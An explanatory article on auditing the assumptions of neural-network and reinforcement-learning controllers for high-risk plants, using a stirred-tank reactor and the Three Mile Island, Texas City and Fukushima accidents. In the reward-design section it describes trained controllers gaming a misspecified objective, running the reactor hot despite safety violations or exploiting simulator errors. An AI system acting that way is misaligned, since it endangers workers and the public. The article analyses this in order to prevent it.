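# Auditing the assumptions of learned AI controllers before use in high-risk plants

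## Learned controllers in plants and the assumptions they rest on

An industrial controller reads measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow, and sets the valves, pumps and heaters that change them. Most controllers follow rules and equations written by an engineer. A learned controller is a program that learned its mapping from measurements to actions by training on plant records or in a simulator. The mapping is usually a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable numbers (its weights) that a training algorithm tunes until the outputs score well by some measure. Researchers have applied learned controllers to reactors, distillation columns, bioreactors and cooling towers, where the equipment's response is often strongly nonlinear and conventional methods need a good model or a lot of computing.

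A learned controller learns to run a plant under the conditions it was trained in. If the simulated reactor had clean cooling surfaces, the network learned to control a reactor in that condition, and its behavior with fouled surfaces is unknown. Proofs and tests of the controller also depend on assumed conditions. Before such a controller runs a chemical, nuclear or energy plant, much of an auditor's work is therefore finding out what its developers assumed about the plant and whether those assumptions are true.

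### The layers of plant control

Plants divide control among layers that work at different speeds. At the bottom are single feedback loops, most of which run a PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative). With e the gap between the wanted value, or setpoint, and the measured one, the output is

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

A basic PID (proportional-integral-derivative) loop reads one measurement and adjusts one valve. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term keeps adjusting the valve while an error persists, and the derivative term damps fast changes. Because every adjustment changes the next measurement, the controller and plant form a closed loop. A controller can therefore cause growing oscillations even when each of its actions looks sensible on its own.

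Model predictive control (MPC) coordinates several such loops. At each time step, it uses a model of the plant to predict the next stretch of operation, finds the sequence of moves that minimizes an objective within the stated limits, applies only the first move, and repeats the process from the next measurement. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), an open-source collection of simulated chemical processes, uses an MPC whose objective adds up squared distances from the setpoint and squared changes in the control moves. This MPC has a perfect model and is given the coming disturbances in advance, so no plant could run it, and it serves as a performance ceiling for other controllers. Ordinary MPC also depends on assumptions, since its predictions are only as good as its model. But a reviewer can read its model and limits as equations in the program, whereas in a trained network they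 only influence the weights.

Supervisory control is even slower, operating over minutes or hours. It determines setpoints for the layers below, such as the reactor temperature that yields the most product at current prices.

When a measurement crosses an alarm limit, the alarm alerts an operator, who has limited time to work out the cause and act. On fast equipment, there may not be enough time to do this.

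The last of these layers is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. When a measurement passes a trip point, the system brings the plant to a safe state whatever the controller does, typically by stopping a feed or opening a relief path. If it shared a sensor with the controller, one wrong reading could make both fail.

Learned controllers today belong in a plant's control layers, outside its safety instrumented systems. Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, point out that IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems. In the control layers, they find networks in several positions. A network may compute the control action itself, serve as the plant model inside a conventional controller, or estimate a quantity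 from sensor signals. It may also supervise existing PID loops or tune an MPC. The position matters a lot to an audit because a network that only adjusts setpoints within a narrow band can do much less harm than one that moves the coolant valve.

Industrial use of learned controllers lags well behind research. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, Braniff and Tian (2025) judged that reinforcement learning, the most studied training method, was not yet widely used in chemical and energy systems. They attributed this to distrust of its trial-and-error phase and the difficulty of interpreting the resulting controller. Exceptions include installations at ENEOS Materials in Japan and at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

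### A cooled stirred-tank reactor

A single small reactor illustrates most of what an audit has to deal with. Substance A flows into a stirred tank and reacts to form B, giving off heat. Coolant in a jacket around the tank removes the heat, and a neural network controller sets the coolant temperature. Control engineers have studied this system since Amundson and Aris's work in the 1950s. *Robust MPC with Zone Tracking* (2023) treats it as a benchmark process, and *MPC for nonlinear systems* (2026) still uses a variant with the same activation energy and feed temperature.

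Two balances describe it, one for material and one for heat:

V·dc/dt = q·(cf − c) − V·k(T)·c

V·ρcp·dT/dt = q·ρcp·(Tf − T) + V·H·k(T)·c − UA·(T − Tc)

Here c is the concentration of A in the tank and T is the reactor temperature. The reaction speeds up with temperature according to k(T) = k0·exp(−(E/R)/T). The values below come from a textbook example by Seborg, Edgar, Mellichamp and Doyle. A University of Notre Dame course notebook, *Exothermic Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor*, reproduces the example with code.

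| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Flow in and out | q | 100 L/min |
| Liquid volume | V | 100 L |
| Feed concentration | cf | 1 mol/L |
| Feed temperature | Tf | 350 K |
| Rate constant (pre-exponential factor) | k0 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ per min |
| Activation energy over gas constant | E/R | 8750 K |
| Heat of reaction (released) | H | 5 × 10⁴ J/mol |
| Density times heat capacity | ρcp | 239 J/(L K) |
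| Heat-transfer term | UA | 5 × 10⁴ J/(min K) |
| Coolant temperature (the controller's output) | Tc | 300 K at the operating point |

At 350 K, k comes to 1.0 per minute, and the material balance then settles at 0.5 mol/L. The reaction releases V·H·k·c = 100 × 50,000 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5 million J/min. The feed arrives at 350 K as well and so takes up no heat, which leaves the coolant to remove UA·(T − Tc) = 50,000 × 50 = 2.5 million J/min. The two sides balance. (The notebook's solver finds 350.08 K, because it starts from a slightly differently rounded activation energy.)

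A balance of this kind can be unstable. If the reactor warms by 1 K, heat removal rises by 73,900 J/min. Of this, 50,000 comes from the wider temperature gap to the coolant and 23,900 from the feed, which is now colder than the tank. The same warming raises k by (E/R)/T² = 8750/350², or 7.1 percent, which would add about 178,600 J/min of heat if the concentration of A stayed the same. But the faster reaction uses up more A, and once the concentration settles at its new, lower value, only half of that increase remains, about 89,000 J/min. Each kelvin of warming therefore adds some 15,000 J/min more heat than the extra cooling removes, and the temperature keeps rising from 350 K unless something adjusts the coolant. Similarly, if the reactor cools slightly, it keeps cooling and the reaction dies down.

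The runaway is quick. Integrating the two balances from 351 K and 0.5 mol/L, with the coolant held at 300 K, gives a reactor temperature above 355 K after about 25 seconds. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) sets the limits for this reactor at 345 K and 355 K and allows coolant between 285 and 315 K. The jacket can barely cool the reactor at that upper limit. At 355 K and 0.5 mol/L, coolant at 285 K and the cooler incoming feed together absorb only about 2 percent more heat than the reaction releases, and by 356 K they absorb less than it releases.

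With 300 K coolant, the reactor's equations balance at three temperatures. Near 325 K, only about an eighth of the feed reacts, and near 370 K the reactor is too hot. An operator would run it at the balance point between these two because that point is profitable, even though it needs constant correction.

A simple correction, lowering the coolant temperature by 2 K for every kelvin the measured temperature is above 350 K, makes the linearised balances stable as long as the coolant responds immediately and the thermometer is accurate. A conventional control loop like this is the natural fallback when an operator switches off the learned controller.

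### Three ways to train a controller

Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error, without examples of correct actions. At each step, the training program passes the simulated state to the network, which outputs a coolant temperature. The program then advances the simulator using that temperature and computes a reward. Over many episodes, it adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ·r], where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count less.

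Bo and colleagues did this for the reactor above. Their controller earned 10,000 points for each step that ended inside a control invariant set and lost 1,000 for each that ended outside. From any state in such a set, some permitted coolant temperature keeps the next state in the set, so the reactor can be kept there indefinitely. For this reactor, the set is smaller than the box of limits because, at some concentrations, the temperature can be between 345 and 355 K when no permitted coolant temperatures can keep the reactor within its limits. They trained 20 policies, each for 10,000 episodes of 200 steps, and then tested each policy on another 10,000 simulated episodes. The best policy left the set in 0.02 percent of test episodes and the worst in 13.9 percent, with an average of 8.4 percent across all 20.

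All 20 networks had the same training method, reward, simulator and amount of training. The spread in their results should concern an auditor more than their average. Evidence about one trained network does not carry over to another produced by the same method, so an audit has to cover a specific file of weights and be reopened after retraining.

Learned controllers are trained in simulators because training on a real plant would take too long. At the six-second control interval used by Bo and colleagues, two million steps would take about 139 days on a real reactor. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) used a simulated stirred-tank reactor with one-minute steps. One algorithm needed 300,000 steps and another needed three million, which would take more than five years on a real plant. Control would be poor for most of that time. Braniff and Tian trained a standard algorithm on a different simulated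 reactor, which was modelled on a real accident and had a safety limit of 480 K. The temperature exceeded that limit once in one trial of 50 episodes and nine times in another.

Imitation learning needs no simulator. It trains a network on the plant's years of operator records, reducing the squared difference between the network's action in each recorded situation and the action the operator took. Bloor and colleagues mention work that combines this with reinforcement learning, so that the network starts from process demonstrations and expert knowledge. The method is attractive because the records come from the actual plant, but they rarely show why operators acted as they did. If an operator lowered the coolant because a colleague phoned about a change in the feed, the record contains a move with no visible cause, and training can only link that move to something else in the record. Good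 operators also avoid dangerous conditions, so the records contain few examples of recovering from them.

The remaining route is to copy an existing optimising controller. Engineers run an MPC program offline on many states and train a network to reproduce its answers, which replaces the optimisation at every time step with a quick calculation. Fink and colleagues cite a cooling-tower controller of this type at CERN. When the MPC uses a linear model, its answers have a known form. The state space splits into regions, and in region i the best action is u = Ki·θ + ri, where θ is the current state and Ki and ri are constants. Braniff and Tian build a network that represents this law exactly, add layers that at first contribute nothing, and train those layers with reinforcement learning. On the 480 K reactor, their version never crossed the limit during training.

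When a network copies an optimiser, the auditor can run the original program at any state and measure how far the network departs from it. The other routes offer no such reference. But the network also copies every error in the original's model. In the Braniff and Tian design, the match is exact only until the added layers start to learn. After training, their controller did slightly worse than its own starting point in four of ten test episodes on the reactor. Braniff and Tian call their confidence in steady improvement heuristic.

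### Assumptions and guarantees

A guarantee is a claim about behaviour, such as "the temperature stays below 355 K", that somebody derives from a proof, a simulation or a test. An assumption is a condition that has to be true for the claim to hold and that could turn out false. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the relation between the two a precise form. They describe a situation u by four things: the real system w, the environment e in which it operates, the model m that engineers analysed, and the offline material x that went into the design, such as training data, calibration logs or trained networks. An abstract guarantee Ĝ concerns only m and x. An operational guarantee G concerns w and e, the plant and its surroundings. The assumption A spans all four, and with ⊨ for "satisfies" the formula is

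(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

If the guarantee holds for the model, and the assumption linking the model to the plant is true, then the guarantee also holds for the plant. Li and colleagues also require that an assumption be falsifiable. They rejected statements like "the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict, and an auditor has good reason to do the same.

The reactor supplies a worked case. Bo and colleagues put a safety supervisor between the network and the process. This piece of software takes each proposed coolant temperature, predicts the next state with the model, and lets the action through only if the prediction lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise it retrains the network on the spot or, failing that, uses a stored safe action. They prove that a reactor which starts inside the set never leaves it. That is Ĝ. Among its conditions is an A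 that sounds harmless: the next state of the reactor equals the predicted one. (The proof also allows unlimited retraining within a single time step, which is why the practical version needs the stored actions.)

When assumption A held, the simulated reactor stayed inside the set in all 10,000 episodes. A second test made the assumption false by adding random disturbances of up to 0.1 mol/L and 2 K. It shrank the set to allow for these disturbances, but the supervisor still used a prediction that ignored them. In 28 of 10,000 episodes, the reactor left the set when it was predicted to stay inside.

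The theorem is still true of the model, but after the 28 episodes it can no longer be cited for the disturbed reactor. The other 9,972 episodes went well, but the formula doesn't guarantee those results either. When A is false, G may still be true, but the proof no longer gives a reason to believe it. A plant can run for a long time without anyone noticing that A is false.

Bo and colleagues then changed the supervisor to search for the worst disturbance within the stated bounds before allowing an action, and the number of failures returned to zero. The guarantee now required disturbances to stay within 0.1 mol/L and 2 K, rather than an exact prediction. Whether they do depends on the equipment upstream of the reactor and cannot be settled by work on the network. Both the "model" and the "plant" in this experiment were simulations, so the method remained untested on a physical reactor.

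### Where assumptions enter

A controller trained on plant records relies on the plant continuing to resemble those records. Li and colleagues call this assumption "no distribution shift" and use it as their leading example. It means that observations in operation follow the same statistical pattern as the data used in design. If a reactor's feed always arrived at 350 K during a year of records, those records contain no data on operation with feed at 340 K, however many rows they have.

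The simulator adds physical assumptions. *Robust MPC with Zone Tracking* states two of them for this reactor, perfect mixing and constant volume. Constant volume is a modeling choice, and the variant in *MPC for nonlinear systems* lets the liquid level change. Every number in the table above is also an assumption. For example, UA = 50,000 J/(min K) assumes a certain level of jacket cleanliness, and the real value will drift. The resulting gap between simulator and plant is called model mismatch.

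Assumptions in the training objective are easier to overlook, because the objective looks like a statement of what the owner wants. In *PC-Gym*'s reactor exercise, the reward includes a term for changes in coolant temperature, but its weight is zero. A network can therefore jump from one end of the permitted range, 295 to 302 K, to the other between steps 25 seconds apart without penalty. This rests on the unstated assumption that a real cooling system could follow. The objective can also affect how safe the trained controller is. When Bo and colleagues based the reward, the starting states and the resets on the box of limits instead of the invariant set, the average failure rate rose from 8.4 to 34.3 percent.

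The reactor network of Bo and colleagues receives the true concentration of A at every step. On many plants, temperature readings are available within seconds, but concentration measurements arrive late, from an analyser or a laboratory sample, so the concentration must be estimated in the meantime. Fink and colleagues add that small changes in a network's input can produce unexpected or unsafe outputs, and that ordinary sensor noise can cause such changes.

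The test suite, the set of scenarios that the controller must pass before use, also rests on assumptions about which scenarios matter and what counts as the plant. The failure rates above came from tests on the same model used to train the policies, and every episode started inside the invariant set. Such tests measure how well the training went. If the model had the wrong value for UA, all 10,000 test episodes would repeat the error.

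## How a false assumption becomes a plant failure

A wrong value of UA can remain in a simulator for years without causing harm. It becomes dangerous when the plant reaches a state in which the error changes what the controller does and no other layer corrects the result. Investigators have traced this sequence in the accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the Texas City refinery in 2005 and the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. None of these plants had a learned controller. People and conventional equipment acted on the false assumptions, but a learned controller would depend on the same kinds of instruments and valves.

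### Readings that stand in for something else

Many readings in a control room are substitutes for the quantity that matters. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve opened as it should to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. A lamp on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve was closed, and the leak went on for more than two hours, according to the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

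The operators were also trying to hold a set water level in the pressurizer, a vessel connected to the reactor, and feared that the whole system was filling up. They cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100, and much of the core had no water around it for long periods. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the supply alone.

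According to the President's Commission, the plant installed the lamp after the relief valve stuck open a year before the accident. This fix introduced the assumption that helped cause the accident, so an auditor should examine past corrective measures as closely as the original design.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how a crew at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower while restarting it. The crew pumped flammable liquid into the tower for over three hours while none flowed out. The level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet and falling, but the liquid was actually at 158 feet. Ten minutes later, liquid spilled over the top, the relief valves opened, and a geyser of fuel rose from a vent stack and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

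The transmitter measured the buoyant force on a submerged body and converted it to a level using an assumed liquid density. Once liquid covers the body completely, only a change in the liquid's density changes the force. Heating makes the liquid less dense, so the reading can fall while the tower fills. The refinery's outdated data sheet also gave the wrong density, which led to a faulty calibration. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed, so the false reading looked right to him. A separate high-level alarm had worn parts and did not sound, and dirt had made the sight glass unreadable for years.

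An engineer can often catch this kind of error because the readings contradict each other. The displays showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The 4,100 figure was false, but even with it, the two flows implied a gain of about 2,000 barrels in three hours, which contradicted the falling level reading. The control system showed the flows on different screens and did not calculate the balance. A network that received only the level reading could not have calculated it.

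### Commands that the equipment does not carry out

A valve may respond to a command late, partly or not at all. Emergency pumps at Three Mile Island started automatically to feed the steam generators, but closed valves on both lines blocked the water. In the weeks before the Texas City accident, operators twice tried to move a pressure control valve from the control board, and colleagues outside saw that it did not move. A supervisor who knew of the fault signed a checklist stating that all control valves worked. That valve did not cause the overfilling, but the signed checklist would have given an auditor false evidence about the equipment.

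A lost command does further damage when the controller keeps learning during operation. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes the problem for home heating. If a network fault keeps a new setpoint from reaching the thermostat, an ordinary MPC loses one move. A learning controller may log the move as executed, then learn to associate the room's next temperature with an action that never took place. Repeated errors like this can make the controller unstable. The remedy is to read the setpoint back from the thermostat before training on the record. The lamp at Three Mile Island had no equivalent check because there was no sensor on the valve itself.

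Slow equipment alone can destabilise a control loop. For the stirred-tank reactor, the simple rule of 2 K of extra cooling per kelvin of overheating works if the coolant responds immediately. If the coolant instead approaches its commanded temperature gradually, the linearised balances give growing oscillations once its time constant τ, the time it needs to cover 63 percent of a step, exceeds about nine seconds. An engineer would see the measured coolant temperature diverge from the commanded one, and each swing of the reactor temperature exceed the last. A command that stays at the limit of its range is another warning, because the controller cannot correct any further in that direction.

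### Margin lost to slow change

Deposits on the reactor's jacket gradually reduce UA. If the controller removes any lasting temperature error, as the integral term of a PID loop does, the reactor stays at 350 K and the coolant must keep removing 2.5 million J/min. This requires a coolant temperature of 350 − 2,500,000/UA. The coldest permitted coolant is 285 K, so the spare cooling is 65·UA − 2,500,000.

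| Loss of heat transfer | UA, J/(min K) | Coolant needed | Spare cooling, J/min |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 300.0 K | 750,000 |
| 10 percent | 45,000 | 294.4 K | 425,000 |
| 20 percent | 40,000 | 287.5 K | 100,000 |
| 23 percent | 38,500 | 285.1 K | 2,500 |

The reactor temperature is the same in every row, so its chart stays flat. After a 20 percent loss of heat transfer, 87 percent of the spare cooling is gone, and a feed disturbance that the clean reactor absorbed could now start a runaway. The only sign is that the coolant temperature falls over weeks or months.

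A network that sets the coolant temperature from present readings, with no memory of past errors, would fail differently. The 2 K rule is a simple controller of this type. With a 10 percent loss of heat transfer, it settles at about 353.5 K, and with a 13 percent loss it reaches the 355 K limit while the coolant is still at 290 K. The reactor temperature visibly drifts, and the plant breaks its limit with cooling still available. An auditor must therefore know which type of controller is running to tell where the fouling will show up on the charts.

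Safeguards wear out unobserved too. Investigators at Texas City found no maintenance history for the level transmitter in the five years before the accident.

### Conditions outside the design range

The designers of Fukushima Daiichi assumed a maximum flood level of 3.1 metres above sea level. A tsunami from Chile had reached this height at a port in the same prefecture in 1960. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recounts in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that the designers took the lack of records of large tsunamis starting close to the site as support for their figure.

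In 2009 TEPCO, the plant's operator, raised its estimate of the tsunami height to 6.1 metres and lifted some pump motors. A trial calculation from the same period assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the coast and gave a height of about 15 metres. TEPCO and the regulator wanted further study, and neither acted in the meantime. The wave that struck on 11 March 2011 was about as high as the trial calculation had predicted.

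The earthquake's shaking under five of the reactor buildings was also significantly stronger than the designers had estimated, yet the IAEA found no sign that it had notably damaged safety equipment. The builders had left ample margin for shaking but no comparable margin for flooding. Both assumptions were false, and the outcomes differed because the plant could tolerate more error about shaking than about flooding.

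In a chemical plant, the first sign of a false assumption is usually a measurement outside the range of the training records, such as feed at a new temperature, but at Fukushima it was a calculation. Someone has to compare new estimates with the assumed values and have the authority to restrict operation while the estimates are still disputed.

### Protection that shares the false assumption

Plants have several layers of protection so that one can fail without an accident. This works only if the layers do not fail for the same reason. At Fukushima, the flood disabled the equipment for normal operation, the equipment for recovering from disturbances and the safety systems for accidents together. It also knocked out most of the emergency power, including the supply to instruments.

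The shared assumption at Texas City was written into a safety review of the relief system. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the review had concluded the tower could not credibly overfill, partly because it had a level transmitter with an alarm. The review could therefore be used to justify not preparing for an overfill, even though failure of those same instruments would cause one. The tower had no automatic shutdown on high level.

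A learned controller and its software safety check can also share a false assumption. Bo and colleagues' safety supervisor made its predictions with the model used in training, so a wrong UA would have affected both it and the network. Statistical checks before deployment are also valid only under certain conditions. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a method for deciding whether a trained controller may be deployed, bases its guarantees on four assumptions and a stated set of operating requirements, and warns that miscalibrated use outside those requirements could degrade safety.

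A shared assumption is very hard to see during normal operation. Drawings and documents can reveal it by showing that two safeguards use the same sensor, data sheet or model, or stand at the same height above sea level. An auditor can look for it by supposing that one reading is wrong and tracing that reading through every layer to see which layers would still act.

### What carries over from these accidents

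The physical causes of plant failure are the same under a learned controller. A network cannot correct for a miscalibrated transmitter if it has no way to check it, and it cannot cool a reactor through a stuck valve. Management can also still fail, because people have to maintain the sensors and act on unwelcome estimates.

A learned controller does not itself have the human problems of fatigue and poor communication. The Texas City operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, and the day shift learned of the night's work mainly from one vague line in a logbook. Operators at Three Mile Island faced more than 100 alarms early in the accident, whereas a network reads all its inputs at every step. But these problems return when the controller hands a disturbed plant back to a tired operator who has not been running it.

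Operators can also do things that the network cannot, such as sending someone to look at a valve or using information that no sensor provides. An engineer can usually explain why a conventional controller responds as it does to a strange combination of readings, but with a network, it is possible that nobody has considered that combination.

### Reactor cooling without pumps

Losing a coolant pump can force a submarine to shut down its reactor and lose power. The reactor can instead run at reduced power on natural circulation, in which heated water rises and cooled water sinks, carrying heat away without pumps. The nominal model for pumped operation no longer holds in this state. Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (2026), trained a controller for this state in simulation.

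The researchers' simplified cooling loop has two legs, each with a heat exchanger and four heaters that represent the reactor's heat. The network receives the vessel's tilt and each leg's temperature at the current and two previous steps, and switches the eight heaters on or off. In simulated tests, the network kept the temperature below the limit from a range of starting temperatures and angles. When the researchers simulated a heat-exchanger fault, the network reduced the heating further.

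With reinforcement learning, Montana and colleagues did not need to write an analytical model of natural circulation, but their simulator still had to represent it. Their assumptions about it therefore moved from the controller's equations to the simulator. They also tested the network with wrong temperatures, after training it with errors of up to 1 K chosen to make its decision as uncertain as possible. Once an initial transient had passed, it kept the loop below the limit with errors of 4 K, but it failed with larger errors. These results come entirely from simulation, so they do not show how much error a real reactor would tolerate.

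Researchers trained a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, to imitate the network and show what it had learned. The tree matched up to 97 percent of the network's choices. One branch turns off heaters in the first leg when the temperature exceeds 337.45 K, just below the 338 K limit. If the thermometer always read 1 K low, this branch would not turn the heaters off until the actual temperature passed 338.45 K, which is over the limit. This constant error differs from the changing errors tested in the study.

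The network had also learned to turn on all the heaters when one leg is much hotter than the other. Montana and colleagues call this undesirable but arguably not a concern, because the physics of the modelled loop keeps the two temperatures close together. That reasoning holds only if the thermometers work. If one failed and read far too low, the network could receive two very different readings and turn on all the heaters.

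### What the training objective assumes

A reward function has to assign a penalty to a safety violation, and the size of that penalty is an assumption about how much harm the violation does. Suppose that running a reactor hot earns 1 unit of reward an hour more than running it cautiously, but causes a violation every 200 hours on average. If each violation subtracts 100 units, hot running gains 200 units and loses 100 over those 200 hours. Successful training will therefore produce a policy that runs the reactor hot, despite the violations. The algorithm has worked correctly, but on an objective that treats one violation as equal to 100 hours of extra production.

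With a bonus of b per hour and a penalty of P per violation, hot running scores higher whenever violations are rarer than b/P per hour, so a finite penalty cannot forbid them outright. Raising P to 1,000 reverses the choice in this example, but only if the simulator's violation rate is accurate. If the simulator shows one violation every 2,000 hours when the plant would have one every 200, training again produces a controller that runs hot. Training can also produce a controller that scores well by relying on errors in the simulator.

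Discounting reduces the weight of late penalties. Suppose γ = 0.99 per hour and a violation always arrives after 200 hours, as it might with fouling. The 200 hours of bonus have a discounted value of 86.6 units, while a penalty of 500 has a discounted value of only 67. Training therefore favors the hot policy up to that violation, even though the undiscounted sum is a loss of 300.

The reward that Montana and colleagues used has a similar form. The reward for each step is the number of heaters switched on, minus a constant c if the temperature has reached the limit. They do not give the value of c, which an auditor would need. If c were 10, a policy that kept all eight heaters on and spent a fifth of its time over the limit would average 6 points a step, more than the 5 points for a policy that kept five heaters on and never crossed the limit. Their trained controller did stay below the limit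 in the simulator, so the penalty was evidently large enough there. But a constant penalty is the same whether the temperature is 1 K or 50 K over the limit, which is wrong for equipment that fails at high temperature.

An auditor should ask for the bonus, the penalty and the discount factor, calculate the violation rate they make acceptable, and explain that rate to the plant's owner in plain terms.

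### Learned controllers on real equipment

Learned controllers have already had problems on real equipment. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that inserts and solders cables. An early controller trained by imitation had a low success rate at insertion, and irrelevant parts of the camera image, such as cables already soldered, affected its actions. In the later system, a force sensor (load cell) detects when a cable is stuck, and the robot pulls back and tries again. This check does not depend on how the network interprets an image.

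There is little experience with learned controllers in working plants. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a deployment in a single research factory and predicts additional technical, organisational and economic difficulties in production plants.

No plant accident attributed to a learned controller has become widely known. That is weak evidence of safety, because few such controllers have run in plants, and those have had little time to encounter rare conditions. Accidents are also more likely to appear in company files, regulators' records and incident databases than in research papers. Even there, an investigator might record a stuck valve without saying what kind of program had been operating it. The absence of an accident also does not show that the assumptions are true. Most earlier startups of the Texas City unit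 had also produced high liquid levels in the tower, and its owners had not investigated them.

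## Finding the assumptions and how far each may be wrong

An assumption register lists the conditions that a controller's safety claims depend on. Each entry records where the assumption came from, how far the assumed value may be wrong before the safety requirement fails (its tolerance), how to check it, who owns it, and what happens if it is false. In such a register, the liquid density that was wrong on the Texas City data sheet would have been an entry with a named owner.

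To build a register of assumptions, an auditor uses two established methods of hazard analysis, HAZOP and STPA, to work back from the accidents the plant could have to the conditions that prevent them. Starting from the network instead would produce a long list of training settings, most of them irrelevant to safety. A checklist then helps the team catch kinds of assumption it overlooked, and software can search a simulator for conditions in which the controller fails. Engineers then calculate the tolerance for each assumption.

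### Working back from the hazards

The obvious hazard in the stirred-tank reactor is a temperature above 355 K, but overcooling is also dangerous. If the reaction dies down and the tank settles near 325 K, about seven eighths of substance A stays unreacted. If the tank then returned quickly to 350 K with that much A in it, the reaction would release heat at about 4.4 million J/min, while a clean jacket with coolant at 285 K can remove only 3.25 million J/min.

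HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is a structured "what if" review that engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team of people who design, run and maintain the plant takes one section of it at a time. They combine guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late" with quantities such as flow and temperature, and ask what could cause each deviation, what would follow, and which safeguards exist. For a learned controller, the team should treat every network input and output as another quantity to vary. A few lines of such a review for the reactor might be:

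| Deviation | Possible cause | Assumption for the register |
|---|---|---|
| Less heat removed | Deposits on the jacket | UA stays close to 50,000 J/(min K) |
| Coolant warmer than commanded | Overloaded chiller on a hot day | The cooling system can always supply 285 K |
| Late change in coolant temperature | Sticking valve | The coolant responds as fast as in the simulator |
| More A in the feed | Dosing error upstream | Feed concentration stays near 1 mol/L |
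| Temperature reading too low | Drifting thermometer | The reading is within a stated error of the true value |

A HAZOP is limited by what the team knows, and teams usually consider one deviation at a time. They also dismiss deviations they think are impossible, as happened with overfilling in the Texas City relief review. The reason for dismissing a deviation is itself an assumption, so it belongs in the register.

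STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the control commands and can find dangers that arise when no equipment has failed. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure with its commands and feedback, and identify the commands that would be unsafe. They then look for scenarios that would lead to those commands. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

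- The controller does not give it when the plant needs it, such as leaving the coolant at 300 K while the reactor heats up.
- The controller gives it when it does harm, such as warming the coolant while the tank holds a lot of unreacted A.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long, such as maximum cooling that continues until the reaction dies down.

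A common reason for an unsafe command is that the controller's information about the plant, which Leveson calls its process model, is false. The operators at Three Mile Island had a false process model when they took the lamp to mean that the relief valve was closed.

Although a trained network has no written process model to inspect, an analyst can find out what it depends on by looking for two plant states that give the network identical inputs but need different commands. Suppose the network receives only the reactor's temperature and concentration. At 350 K and 0.5 mol/L, a clean reactor needs coolant at 300 K, while one that has lost 20 percent of its heat transfer capacity (UA) needs 287.5 K. The network will output the same coolant temperature for both, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. Its safety therefore depends on an assumption about UA that appears nowhere in its code.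 Adding a record of recent coolant temperatures to its inputs could help separate the two states, but the register would need an entry on the accuracy of that record.

### A checklist of assumption types

The formula linking assumptions to guarantees comes from the survey by Li and colleagues, which also sorts assumptions into 14 types in four groups. The types come from research on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They work well as a checklist once the hazard analysis is done, and the questions in the table apply them to the reactor.

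| Group | Type | Question for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | System abstraction | Do two balances and perfect mixing describe the tank well enough? |
| Modelling | Model validity | Does the model match the plant over the whole range of intended use? |
| Modelling | Neural regularity | How much can the command change when a reading changes by 0.1 K? |
| Modelling | Neural architecture | Do the inputs arrive in the same order and units as in training? |
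| External constraints | Environment and agents | How far and how fast can the feed change? |
| External constraints | Human behaviour | Will an operator take over in time? |
| External constraints | Faults and tampering | Which sensor failures does the safety claim cover? |
| External constraints | Utility components and priors | Which simulators or pre-trained parts does the claim take as correct? |
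| Physical | Physical dynamics | Does any other reaction release heat at these temperatures? |
| Physical | State envelope | From which temperatures and concentrations may the controller start? |
| Physical | Actuation feasibility | How cold can the coolant get, and how quickly? |
| Physical | Timing and scheduling | Does each command arrive within the control interval? |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing | How large are the errors and delays in the readings? |
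| Interface and estimation | Perception | Does a learned estimator supply any input, and how wrong can it be? |

The survey covers 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance (checks and recovery during operation). Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from them. An assumption could have more than one label. Of the 637 labels, 53.8 percent were for modelling, 19.0 percent for external constraints and 18.7 percent for physical assumptions. Only 8.5 percent were for sensing and perception combined, even though safety was the most common guarantee and often depends on accurate measurements.

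Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, because most papers treated a network as one more mathematical function. The few explicit assumptions typically concerned properties set in training, such as a Lipschitz bound. This is a number L such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for any two inputs x and y to the network f, so it limits how sharply the output can change. For a controller that reads only the temperature, L = 2 would mean that a thermometer error of 1 K shifts the coolant command by at most 2 K. Without such a bound, an auditor cannot tell how much harm a small sensor error can do.

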